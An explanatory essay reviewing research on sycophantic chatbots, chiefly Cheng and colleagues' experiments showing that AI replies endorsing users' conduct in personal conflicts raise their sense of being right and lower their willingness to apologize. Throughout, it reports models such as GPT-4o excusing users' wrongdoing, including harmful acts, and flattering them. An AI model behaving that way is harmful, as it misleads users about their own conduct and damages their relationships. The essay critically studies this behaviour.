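# How validating feedback from an AI affects people's readiness to apologize and make amends

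## Validation, fault and apology

Validating someone means telling them that their feelings, their view of a situation or their conduct are understandable or right. Friends do this for one another, and so do chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which many people now consult about their personal troubles. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from one. In their own experiments, people whose chatbot approved of what they had done in a conflict were more certain that they were right, and less willing to apologize, than people whose chatbot disapproved. The reason for this depends largely on what the chatbot approved of.

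Suppose a woman wants to keep her birthday party small and does not invite her brother. He finds out from the photographs and sends her a hurt message. She is angry with him for making a scene, so she tells a chatbot the story and asks whether she was in the wrong. The outline comes from the preprint of the same study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which used the example of a sibling left off a party list to prompt participants to recall their own conflicts.

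The chatbot might reply that her anger makes sense. She can accept this validation of her feelings and still owe her brother an apology, since people are often understandably angry with someone they have wronged. It might reply that she is a decent person, which validates her self-image, but decent people sometimes treat their brothers badly. Or it might reply that she did nothing wrong. Researchers call this approval of her conduct "action endorsement", and if she believes it, she has little reason to apologize.

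Real replies mix all of these. Cheng and colleagues showed participants a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o to a user who had announced his wife's pregnancy at Christmas, in the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. The reply told him that he was not in the wrong, that wanting to share the news was understandable, that he had been thoughtful about it and that he should not feel guilty. A reply can also express approval without judging whether the user was in the wrong. Stanford University's public summary of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, quotes the answer given to a user who asked about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. It said that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

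Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for an AI's excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. This includes more than agreement with what the user says. If the sister writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that she did what was right for her, it affirms her conduct by disagreeing with her.

Because the definition of social sycophancy includes the word "excessive", measuring it requires a standard for how much affirmation is normal. *ELEPHANT*, by an overlapping team (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), scores several kinds of affirmation separately and compares models with human advisers. On open advice questions, the models validated the user's emotions in 72% of cases and the humans in 22%. The importance of this gap depends on the case, since a new mother who finds it hard to make friends may well benefit from hearing that the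 awkwardness is normal. A high rate of emotional validation is therefore weak evidence about how often the same models tell people they are not at fault.

### From offense to amends

To reconcile with her brother after the missing invitation, the sister has to notice that he is hurt and accept that the hurt is at least partly her fault. Usually she will then feel some guilt, decide to put things right, and act, for example by ringing him, apologizing or asking him to dinner. People do not always follow this order. Some apologize to keep the peace while privately sure that they were right, and some feel guilty long before they have decided whether they did anything wrong. The sequence still helps identify what a chatbot's reply might change. "He is overreacting" could affect whether she sees any real harm, and "You did nothing wrong" could affect whether she accepts fault. "Don't feel guilty"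 could weaken her wish to make amends even if she has already accepted that she acted badly.

Cheng and colleagues measured two points on this path. The first was self-perceived rightness, a person's rating of how right or wrong their own conduct was. The second was repair intention, scored from agreement with three statements: that the person should apologize, should do something to make things better, and should change something about themselves so that it would not happen again. The sister could strongly agree that she should apologize but reject the idea that she should change. She could also agree with all three statements and still never call to apologize.

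Apologies themselves vary in how much they contain. The psychologist Karina Schumann lists eight elements, and reports that apologies with more of them tend to reduce the victim's anger and to seem more sincere. Applied to the party, they might run like this:

| Element | What the sister might write |
| --- | --- |
| Remorse | "I feel terrible about this." |
| Responsibility | "The guest list was my decision." |
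| Admission of wrongdoing | "I was wrong to leave you out." |
| Acknowledgement of harm | "I know it hurt to find out from the photographs." |
| Explanation | "The table only seated ten." |
| Offer of repair | "Let me take you out this week." |
| Promise to behave better | "Next time I'll talk to you first." |
| Request for forgiveness | "Please forgive me." |

Schumann also describes four defensive responses, which people use instead of an apology or mix into one. The sister might justify herself ("it's my birthday and I can invite who I like"), make an excuse ("the restaurant wouldn't take a bigger group"), minimize the harm ("it was only a few drinks") or blame the victim ("you'd have started an argument with Dad"). Some statements could go on either list. "The table only seated ten" is an explanation when it follows "I was wrong to leave you out", but an excuse when it stands alone.

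About half of the eight elements make sense only if the speaker thinks she was at fault. The sister cannot sincerely admit wrongdoing, take responsibility, promise to behave better or ask for forgiveness if she believes she did nothing wrong. If action endorsement persuaded her of that, she could still make a limited apology in which she acknowledges that her brother is hurt, explains herself and offers him dinner.

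An endorsing reply can also give the user an excuse. In one case that Cheng and colleagues collected, a person had left bags of trash hanging from a branch in a park without bins. A human commenter replied that the park has no bins because visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intentions commendable and added that it was "unfortunate that the park did not provide trash bins", which the user could repeat to anyone who objected.

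### How often chatbots endorse conduct

In the first study of their *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of text. The first contained 3,027 open-ended advice questions that a professional columnist or users of the forum site Reddit had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The team chose only posts where readers had decided against the writer. The third contained 6,560 statements that mention potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature on a university document. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download.

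For the advice questions and the harmful acts, the team had GPT-4o sort each reply by whether it explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly did not, endorsed it by implication, or took no stance. They then calculated an action endorsement rate from the explicit replies alone:

explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit non-endorsements)

The human answers to the advice questions scored 39%. The models scored between 77% and 94% and averaged about 87%, 48 percentage points higher than the human answers.

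The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a gap in percentage points. According to Stanford University, it covers the advice questions and the Reddit posts together, where the gaps were 48 and 51 points. On the advice questions, the models endorsed the user's conduct a little more than twice as often as people did. A 49% relative increase would put the models at only about 58% on those questions, far below their actual rate. No ratio can be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate there is zero.

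The 87% figure also needs care, because it covers only the replies that took a side. Every model gave an implicit or neutral answer to more than half of the advice questions, and GPT-4o did so for nearly four in five. When all replies are included, the counts in Cheng and colleagues' preprint work out to explicit endorsement in about 25% of the models' replies and 12% of the human ones, so the models' rate is still roughly double. The team left out the implicit and neutral replies because two human annotators agreed on only 49% of replies when using all four labels, but on 84% when they only had to separate explicit endorsement from explicit non-endorsement.

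On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average when they had to give only a verdict, and in 56% when they could answer freely. The human baseline is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, and it rests on the judgment of one online community with its own norms. Cheng and colleagues accept this as a limitation, though they found similar results when they used paid online raters as the baseline. The objection has some force in a case like the party, because plenty of people think an adult may invite whomever she likes. A model that agreed with them might be reflecting a defensible minority view instead of pleasing the user.

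*ELEPHANT* contains a better answer to that worry. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit readers had sided with the writer, had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side, and gave both versions to the models. In 48% of pairs, the models cleared both parties, which is odd whether or not Reddit readers' moral judgments are sound. The result is not quite conclusive, since the models could choose only between two verdicts, and a judge who thought nobody had behaved badly would also clear both parties. But then nobody would have behaved badly in nearly half of these conflicts, all of which Reddit readers had found easy enough to decide.

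There is no human comparison for the harmful acts. The models endorsed 47% of them on average, again counting only explicit replies. Their rates varied far more than on the advice questions, from 22% for a small model from the Chinese developer Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 endorsed users' conduct in 79% of its explicit replies to advice questions but in only 29% of those about harmful acts, so at least some of the models were responding to how bad the act looked.

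### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025. By September 2026, the leading chat products ran on later models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Three sets of measurements from 2026 cover newer systems, but none includes the action endorsement rate, so there is no newer figure directly comparable to the 51%.

The widest of the three studies is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Conlon and Schwardmann wrote 60 opening messages in which a user describes a decision, such as how much to save or how much money to share with a stranger, and says which way they are leaning. They sent the messages to 102 models from 17 companies and counted the arguments in each first reply. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This lean showed no significant trend among models released since 2024; the estimate was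 a fall of about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Giving more reasons for a plan is different from excusing something the user has already done, so the study is evidence of a persistent lean towards the user but only indirect evidence of action endorsement.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is closer to the sister's situation. The company analyzed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. In one common form, Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Users pushed back most often in relationship conversations. Across all topics, the sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

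Anthropic then built training material from these patterns. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in a deliberately hard test that started from real conversations where earlier versions had already given in. Anthropic graded its own product with its own model, and it cannot say how much of the drop came from the new training. The 25% is a share of all relationship conversations, including those of people who had done nothing wrong, and the grader counted undue praise and giving in under pressure as well as approval of conduct. Comparing it with the 51% from 2025 therefore does not show that the problem has halved.

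The most recent figures are from November 2026. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models the same Reddit conflicts through the consumer apps that most people use and through the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use. Their pooled rates combine emotional validation, softened criticism, acceptance of the user's framing and clearing both sides of blame in a conflict. ChatGPT-5.3 scored 82% in the app and 64% through the programming interface, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64% and 45%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 57% and 47%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored lower in the app (61%) than through the programming interface (68%).

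Clearing both sides of a conflict is the behavior here closest to action endorsement, and how often it happened depended heavily on whether the model was used through its app or the programming interface. ChatGPT did it 24 percentage points more often in the app, while DeepSeek did it for 43% of conflicts in the app and 82% through the programming interface. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the programming interface, so their 2025 figure for it may differ considerably from what people saw in the app. Because the newer results differ in opposite directions for ChatGPT and DeepSeek, they are not a reliable guide to whether that figure is too high or too low.

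## What experiments with chatbots found

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how a chatbot's approval affects people. In each one, some participants got replies that endorsed their conduct in a conflict, and the others got replies that condemned it. Everyone then rated how right they had been and whether they ought to make amends. The team preregistered the experiments by putting its hypotheses and main analyses on record before collecting data. The 2,405 participants were all fluent English speakers based in the United States.

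The experiments in the paper are Studies 2a, 2b and 3. In Studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict. In Study 3, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict of their own.

### Imagined conflicts

For Study 2a, Cheng and colleagues picked four Reddit posts whose writers were at fault according to the top comment but not according to GPT-4o. One was about the pregnancy announcement at Christmas, in the home of a sister-in-law who had just miscarried. In another, a woman and her 16-year-old daughter were staying with the woman's sister, who texted the girl that she was running late and asked her to cook dinner. The girl refused, the sister lost her temper, and the mother called the sister delusional for expecting a personal chef. The third writer was a 15-year-old girl whose aunt had looked after her for much of her childhood. At her birthday dinner,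 she told her mother, in front of her mother's family, that the aunt was the one who had really raised her. The last writer, who had married into great wealth, gave a cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer purse. This infuriated the girl's mother, who had spent less.

The team recruited 832 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and dropped 28 who failed an attention check. The remaining 804 each read one story and then one reply from an AI. Their average age was 38, and about a quarter had to imagine being the 15-year-old.

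The endorsing replies were GPT-4o's own. To get critical ones, the team had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to reach the opposite verdict, using the Reddit commenter's arguments. In the pregnancy case, the critical reply told the expectant father that he had been inconsiderate, that he could have waited and told his parents in private, and that the decision was also his wife's to make. It added that this kind of insensitivity probably helped explain why his sister-in-law was not close to his family. Nothing in the story supports that last remark, since the father had mentioned only that she was not close to her own family.

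After reading the reply, participants wrote a few sentences about how they might feel and act, and then a message to the other person in the story. They then answered the main questions on scales from 1 to 7. A single question measured self-perceived rightness. The three statements about apologizing, making things better and changing oneself measured repair intention. All three begin with "I should", as in "I should apologize for what happened", so they measure what people think they ought to do, which is a little different from what they plan to do. The researchers averaged the three answers into one score because the answers tended to rise and fall together. A lower score could therefore come from less willingness to apologize, or mainly from less willingness to change.

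Study 2a also varied the tone of the replies. Half were plain. For the other half, GPT-4o rewrote the same content to sound like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". Study 2b used only the plain replies, with 801 new participants, and varied whether people believed the reply came from an AI or another person.

### Participants' own conflicts

To find people with a suitable conflict to talk about in Study 3, Cheng and colleagues showed recruits short examples and asked whether they had been through something "very similar". Besides the sibling left off the party list, the examples were a partner upset about a visit to an ex's art show, a friend angry that someone had told her crush she liked him, and a friend going through a breakup who found it hard to hear about someone else's new relationship. In every example, the speaker had upset someone without meaning to. The team wanted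 conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, and kept the stakes low to avoid distressing anyone. Of 1,713 recruits, 881 had no very similar experience and did not continue. Another 32 failed an attention check, which left 800.

These participants described what had happened from their own side and then chatted with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns, in which they could ask questions, argue or request a verdict. The chatbot's system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see, differed between the two groups. One version instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both instructed it to be polite, respectful and empathic, and not to suggest any action, including an apology, unless the user asked about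 it. Participants who were readier to apologize after talking to the critical chatbot were therefore not simply taking its advice, unless they had asked for it.

The prompts determined whether each chatbot would criticize or endorse the participant, regardless of how the participant had behaved. In Studies 2a and 2b, the Reddit readers' judgment provides at least a rough standard for who was at fault. Study 3 has no such standard, so we cannot tell from its results which group ended up with the more accurate view of what they had done.

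The endorsing chatbot was fairly realistic. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5, without the special instructions, the same conversations up to each turn and recorded their replies. Both endorsed users' conduct at rates close to the endorsing chatbot's and far above the critical one's. Because another chatbot had begun the conversations, these rates don't quite measure what the two models would have said on their own. Still, the critical chatbot was clearly the unusual one, and few people in 2025 would have met anything like it in a commercial product.

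### How far the ratings moved

In all three experiments, people who received endorsement saw themselves as more in the right and were less willing to make amends than people who received criticism. The table gives the differences in points on the seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and the percentage change relative to the criticized group.

| Experiment | Self-perceived rightness | Repair intention |
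| --- | --- | --- |
| 2a: imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39), 62% higher | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03), 28% lower |
| 2b: imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88), 43% higher | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71), 21% lower |
| 3: own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26), 25% higher | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22), 10% lower |

All the intervals comfortably exclude zero, and only the one for repair intention in Study 3 comes near it. The results held when Cheng and colleagues used a statistical model that does not assume equal steps between points on the scale, and when they adjusted for age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI.

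The percentages depend on where the scale starts, so they are less informative than they look. If the scale ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same half-point drop in Study 3 would be a fall of about 13%. The effect size d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, is a better guide. Calculated from the confidence intervals, d in Study 3 was about 0.6 for rightness and 0.26 for repair intention. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect on repair intention means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked to the critical chatbot would be more ready to make amends roughly 57 times out of 100.

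In Study 3, the kind of conflict mattered at least as much for repair intention as the chatbot did. People who had left someone out scored 0.67 points higher on repair intention than people who had meddled in someone else's business. They also scored about half a point lower on rightness, a smaller difference than the roughly one point between the chatbots. The sister in our example would probably have been more willing than most participants to make amends, whichever chatbot she talked to.

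In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote in the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of those in the critical condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the endorsing condition. The instructions probably contributed to this large gap. Participants had to write to the other person "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong", and the AI replies had just given them one of those two verdicts. Many may have passed on the verdict they had read. I am more surprised that half of the participants in the endorsing condition apologized or admitted fault right after reading, in the role of an imagined character, that they were not in the wrong.

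Tone made no detectable difference to either outcome. In Study 2a, the gap in repair intention between endorsement and criticism was 1.34 points with plain replies and about 1.55 with friendly ones. The interval for the difference between those gaps runs from 0.65 points wider to 0.22 points narrower with the friendly tone, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For rightness, the gaps were almost identical, at 2.07 and 2.00.

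Study 2a did not test whether emotional validation affects people's willingness to apologize. It varied how friendly the wording was while keeping the verdict fixed, and no condition validated someone's feelings without also judging whether they were at fault. Even the plain endorsing reply to the expectant father called his wish to share the news understandable, and the friendly version of the critical reply still told him that he was in the wrong.

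### Why the effect was smaller for real conflicts

The difference in repair intention was less than half as large in Study 3 as in either study with imagined conflicts. The designs differed in several ways, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The group averages, which can be estimated from the published differences and percentages, help a little.

The endorsed groups' average rightness ratings were between 5.1 and 5.3 in every study. The criticized groups averaged about 3.3 in Study 2a and 3.6 in Study 2b, on the "wrong" side of the midpoint of 4, but slightly above 4 in Study 3. People more readily accepted that an imagined character had been in the wrong than that they themselves had been.

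This may be ordinary self-defense, but it may also reflect the choice of conflicts. In each Reddit story, a human commenter had already found a convincing case against the writer, and the critical replies used that case. In Study 3, the chatbot had to make a case against someone using only that person's own account, in a kind of conflict that the researchers had picked for its ambiguity. Participants also knew far more about their own conflicts than they had typed, while readers of a short story knew only what it told them. If the chatbot told the sister that she had been cruel to leave her brother out, for example, she could remember the three earlier parties he had ruined.

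Repair intention followed a different pattern. The gap narrowed mostly because the endorsed group was more willing to make amends in real conflicts, scoring between 4.2 and 4.4, compared with 3.7 and 3.9 in the imagined ones. The most likely reason is that the other person was real. Someone can think she was entitled to hold a small party and still want to be on good terms with her brother. A one-point difference in rightness went with a difference in repair intention of about 0.7 points in the imagined conflicts and about half a point in the real ones.

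The conflicts in Study 3 were also in the past. Some participants had presumably apologized long ago, and others had lost touch with the person they fought with. A conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to change their answers much, which would reduce the average effect. The effect might be larger for someone who opens a chatbot an hour after a quarrel, while still deciding what to text back, but nobody has measured this.

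### Approval mixed with criticism

The most serious problem with these experiments is that they lacked a neutral comparison group. They compared people who heard that their conduct was acceptable with people who heard that it was unacceptable. Both messages could have changed people's minds, so the difference between the groups is the sum of the two effects.

Take the repair scores in Study 3. A gap of 0.49 points that is 10% of the comparison mean implies averages near 4.9 for the criticized group and 4.4 for the endorsed group. (The 10% is rounded, and a regression table in the preprint suggests values closer to 4.7 and 4.2. The argument is the same either way, because it depends only on the gap.) Now suppose that a further group had talked to a chatbot that took no position on their conduct:

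| Average repair intention in the neutral group | Effect of approval | Effect of criticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.9 | lowers it by about 0.5 | none |
| 4.65 | lowers it by about 0.25 | raises it by about 0.25 |
| 4.4 | none | raises it by about 0.5 |

All three rows fit the published results equally well. If the neutral average is 4.9, approving chatbots are making people less willing to apologize, and removing the approval would solve the problem. If it is 4.4, the sister would be just as ready to apologize after being told she did nothing wrong as after a conversation with no verdict. Removing the approval would then change nothing, and only a chatbot that challenged her would make her more willing to apologize.

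The neutral average could also lie outside this range. Some people hold to their position more firmly when they are criticized. If the critical chatbot had this effect on enough people, a neutral group might have scored above 4.9, and approval would reduce willingness to make amends by more than the published gap. A neutral score below 4.4 would mean that approval makes people more willing to make amends, perhaps because they feel less need to defend themselves. I think this is the least likely outcome when the chatbot approves of the act in dispute, but the data do not rule it out.

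The rightness ratings have the same problem. In Study 3, the endorsed group averaged a little over 5 and the criticized group a little over 4. Criticism caused nearly all of the difference if people who tell their own side of a quarrel usually start at around 5, but approval did if they start at around 4. A rating before the chat would have helped to settle this, but participants rated themselves only afterwards.

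Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is plausible. If someone describes leaving her brother out and the chatbot calmly discusses how to handle his message, she may well conclude that it sees nothing wrong.

But this is a reason to include the neutral group, as well as to interpret its scores with care. If people take a chatbot's silence about fault as approval, the neutral group should score close to the endorsed one, as in the bottom row of the table. That would be important because it would mean chatbots can have this effect without saying anything flattering. Using a comparison group that doesn't talk to a chatbot would also avoid the difficulty. These people could write an account of their conflict and then answer the same questions.

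Some of the same researchers have since built a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a reply without instructions about which side to take, then remove any validating language in a second pass. They write that "active affirmation and active challenge may each have their own effects on users". Participants rated the affirming chatbot well above the neutral one for making them feel validated and recognizing their strengths (d = 0.73). So a neutral condition is workable, even if some people read approval into it.

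The paper does not report repair intention, but two of its findings hint that criticism accounts for a good part of the gap in Study 3. Over three weeks of conversations about personal dilemmas, people with the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, affirmation did not increase blame of the other person compared with a neutral chatbot. This evidence is weak because feeling certain about a career decision or a sleeping habit is not the same as thinking that one treated a friend well, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist.

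News reports tended to overlook this problem. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* described the alternative to flattery in the imagined conflicts as "a neutral response that challenged their behavior", but a response that challenges someone's behavior is not neutral. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* described the comparison models as ones that "gave it to them straight". That is a reasonable description of the replies based on Reddit comments, but not of a chatbot instructed to find the user at fault whatever the facts.

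### Replications and published comments

A search in December 2026 found no direct replication of Study 3 by another team and no study that compared repair intention with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot. Studies 2a and 2b partly replicate each other, since 2b used the same plain replies with new participants and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller differences. Study 3 extended the finding to real conflicts. But all three experiments come from one team and compare approval with criticism.

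The study closest to a replication is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In it, 2,610 people discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot that ran on the same endorsing prompt, and the researchers measured repair intention with the same three statements. The study tested whether warnings would reduce the chatbot's influence, so every participant talked to the endorsing chatbot. Without a comparison group that did not receive endorsement, the results cannot confirm that endorsement lowers repair intention.

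If approval accounts for half of the 0.49-point gap, an experiment would need roughly 950 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. Study 3 had about 400 per group. A small study that found no difference between an endorsing chatbot and a neutral one would therefore be very weak evidence that approval has no effect.

*Science* also published an exchange about the paper. Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), raises questions of method and interpretation but accepts that the randomized experiments show affirming responses making people less willing to put things right. As explained above, the experiments establish only that endorsement and criticism lead to different answers. The research team's reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, defends using strangers with no stake in a conflict as the human standard for how often to side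 with someone. It concedes that close friends might answer differently and that nobody knows in which direction. This dispute affects how sycophantic we should consider the models to be, but has little bearing on how their replies affect people.

### From intentions to apologies

According to the one-line summary of Perry's commentary in the same journal, *In defense of social friction* (2026), sycophantic AI "distorts social judgments and behaviors". The claim about judgments is well supported, but the claim about behaviors is mostly an inference. Participants in Study 3 answered the repair questions right after the chat, as part of a 20-minute survey, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologized. The messages in the other two studies are closer to behavior, but they were addressed to fictional people.

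The effect on actual apologies could be smaller or larger than the effect on intentions. It could be smaller because a half-point shift in agreement with "I should apologize" may fade by the next morning, or vanish when the other person calls and sounds upset. Many people who agree that they should apologize also never do, with or without a chatbot. The effect could be larger because an apology is often a close decision made in a particular moment, so a slight loss of willingness could tip it. A week of silence may also do damage that a later apology does not fully undo.

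At the end of Study 3, every participant learned whether they had talked to an agreeing or a disagreeing chatbot, and that its stance was not a real judgment of their conduct. This was responsible, since the researchers had just used the chatbots to tell hundreds of people that they were right or wrong about real relationships, without regard to the facts. But it would have been hard to isolate the chatbot's effect in a follow-up a week later, because participants would also have been influenced by the correction. A future study could avoid this problem by comparing chatbots that are all defensible to use, such as an ordinary commercial model and one that asks about the other person's side, and by delaying the full explanation until after the follow-up.

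Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk is greatest in the imagined conflicts, where people read a story and a verdict on it, wrote about how the verdict might make them feel and act, and then rated how right they were. Someone with no personal interest in the conflict could easily take the verdict as the expected answer. Participants in Study 3 could draw on their own memories and relationships, and perhaps had less reason to give the answer they thought was expected. If demand effects inflated the results for the imagined conflicts, that would be another reason the effect was smaller in the live chat. The live chat's 0.49 points would then be a better estimate than 1.34 of what happens outside an experiment, though it would still combine the effects of approval and criticism.

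The samples also limit the findings. Cheng and colleagues note that their participants probably reflect American norms, and that people elsewhere may respond differently. Countries differ in when people expect an apology and in how far it counts as an admission of guilt, so even the first repair statement may not mean the same thing everywhere. The participants also consulted a chatbot about their conflict only because they were paid to in a survey. People who seek out a chatbot's opinion may be more upset, more doubtful about what they did, or more eager to hear that they were right, and each of these could change how much the answer affects them.

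## What people weigh before they apologize

People often know that they have behaved badly and still don't say so. In a 2014 study, Karina Schumann and Carol Dweck asked 60 couples who lived together to write down, every evening for a week, anything they had done to their partner that might seem negative. The 114 people who reported offenses listed 295, most of them fairly minor. They apologized for 45% of them, and only about half of those apologies accepted responsibility. "I'm sorry I snapped at you" counted as accepting responsibility, but "I'm sorry" alone did not. By their own account, these people admitted fault after about 23% of their offenses.

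In *The Psychology of Offering an Apology* (2018), Schumann proposes three barriers to apologizing well. People may care too little about the victim or the relationship, feel that admitting the offense threatens their self-image, or expect the apology to fail. A chatbot that comments on a quarrel could affect any of these. Cheng and colleagues measured none of them directly, so connecting their results to the older research on apologies takes some inference.

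### Saying sorry without admitting fault

Victims respond better to an apology that admits fault than to one that only expresses sympathy. In a 2003 experiment by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt, participants imagined that a cyclist had hit and injured them. In one version, the cyclist said he was sorry they were hurt and hoped they would feel better soon. In another, he said the accident was all his fault because he had been going too fast. Participants who imagined the admission were less angry, more willing to forgive and much more likely to accept a settlement than those who imagined only sympathy or no apology.

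The sister who left her brother off the party list could write "I'm sorry you were hurt" while believing a chatbot that told her she did nothing wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, she could also agree that she "should apologize for what happened", which would raise her repair score. Their analysis of participants' letters doesn't separate apology from admission of fault either, because it counted letters containing one together with letters containing the other. If the apologies people still intend to make leave out the admission, an AI's endorsement of their conduct may do more damage than the repair scores suggest.

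In a meta-analysis of 175 studies, Fehr, Gelfand and Nag (2010) found a correlation of 0.40 between apology and forgiveness, slightly higher than the 0.34 between forgiveness and the victim's general tendency to forgive. Some of the correlation between apology and forgiveness probably arises because people are readier to apologize to someone who seems likely to forgive them. The apology also has to seem sincere. In a recent experiment in which 604 people imagined scenarios with and without an offense, apologies that they judged insincere did no better than no apology. That would be a problem for the sister if her mother talked her into apologizing for something she still thought was fine.

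Making amends can improve how others judge a wrongdoer's response more than apologizing does. In *Walk the Talk* (2025), Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues had 300 Americans read about prominent people who had committed acts of prejudice, such as a musician who underpaid the one technician of color on her staff. In the first of their three studies, an apology raised ratings of the person's response by 0.87 points on average, and reparation, such as back pay, raised them by 1.30. The reported effects imply that an apology added about 1.3 points when the person did nothing else, but only about 0.45 when they also made reparation.

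These readers were bystanders judging public figures. Back pay also restores what the technician lost, whereas dinner next week does not give the brother his place at the party. Still, practical amends are important enough to measure separately, and Cheng and colleagues' combined repair score does not separate them.

### Concern for the other person

The Association for Psychological Science's *Why ‘Sorry’ Seems to Be the Hardest Word* describes 2017 work by Schumann and Edward Orehek on closeness and apologies. They had 81 university students each pick a friend and imagine owing that friend an apology. Students who avoided closeness with the friend offered less complete apologies, and more often made excuses, blamed the friend or played down the harm. A second experiment, in which people wrote real emails to someone they had hurt, had similar results. Both findings are correlations, and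 people might avoid closeness with a friend because that friend treats them badly.

A chatbot could weaken the sister's concern by discussing her needs at length and never mentioning what it was like for her brother to find out from the photographs. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that endorsing replies were less likely than critical ones to mention the other person or consider their perspective. They suggest that endorsement may make people less willing to make amends by narrowing their attention to themselves.

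But the critical replies were bound to mention the other person more, because it is hard to tell someone that she was wrong to exclude her brother without mentioning him. The analysis also covers only what the chatbots wrote. Cheng and colleagues did not report asking participants how much they cared about the person they had fallen out with. They measured closeness only between the user and the adviser, in Study 2b.

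Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made interaction with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time, which is a little closer to this barrier. Someone who finds people tiring may well put off a difficult phone call. However, the sister could find people tiring in general and still care a great deal about her brother.

### Threat to self-image

Most people think of themselves as decent, and admitting fault conflicts with that view. Leunissen, Schumann and Sedikides (2021), in *Self-Protection Predicts Lower Willingness to Apologize*, tested whether people who guard their self-image more are less willing to apologize. They gave 196 people an online questionnaire about habits such as "defining your moral standards to fit your actions". The participants then read about five offenses at work, including blaming a colleague for a mistake. Half imagined committing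 the offenses themselves, and half imagined that someone called Joan or John had committed them.

When people imagined themselves as the offender, those who scored one standard deviation higher on self-protection were about half a standard deviation less willing to apologize (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.68). There was no clear link when people judged whether another person, Joan or John, would apologize. This suggests that self-protective people do not simply have a lower opinion of apologies in general.

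Self-protective people also expected to feel less responsible and less guilty. The published coefficients imply that these two feelings account for about three fifths of the link between self-protection and willingness to apologize. But because participants rated everything together, it is uncertain whether the feelings come before the unwillingness to apologize. Someone who has already decided not to apologize may play down their responsibility to justify the decision.

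A chatbot that endorses the user's conduct could reduce her need to protect her self-image in these ways. If the chatbot has told the sister that nobody was at fault, she no longer has to persuade herself that the guest list was the restaurant's fault. Validating her self-image could instead make her more willing to apologize, because admitting fault may be less threatening if she feels secure about being a good person. Schumann found in 2014 that people apologized more fully after writing about a value important to them. Cheng and colleagues' rightness question cannot separate these processes, because it asked people to judge their conduct, not how threatened they felt.

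The threat may also depend on whether people think they can change. In the couples' diaries, people who believed strongly that personality can change were nearly twice as likely to admit fault when they apologized as people who tended to see it as fixed (comparing people one standard deviation above and below the average). The two groups were about equally likely to apologize, although the summary by the Association for Psychological Science implies otherwise. They also felt about equally responsible.

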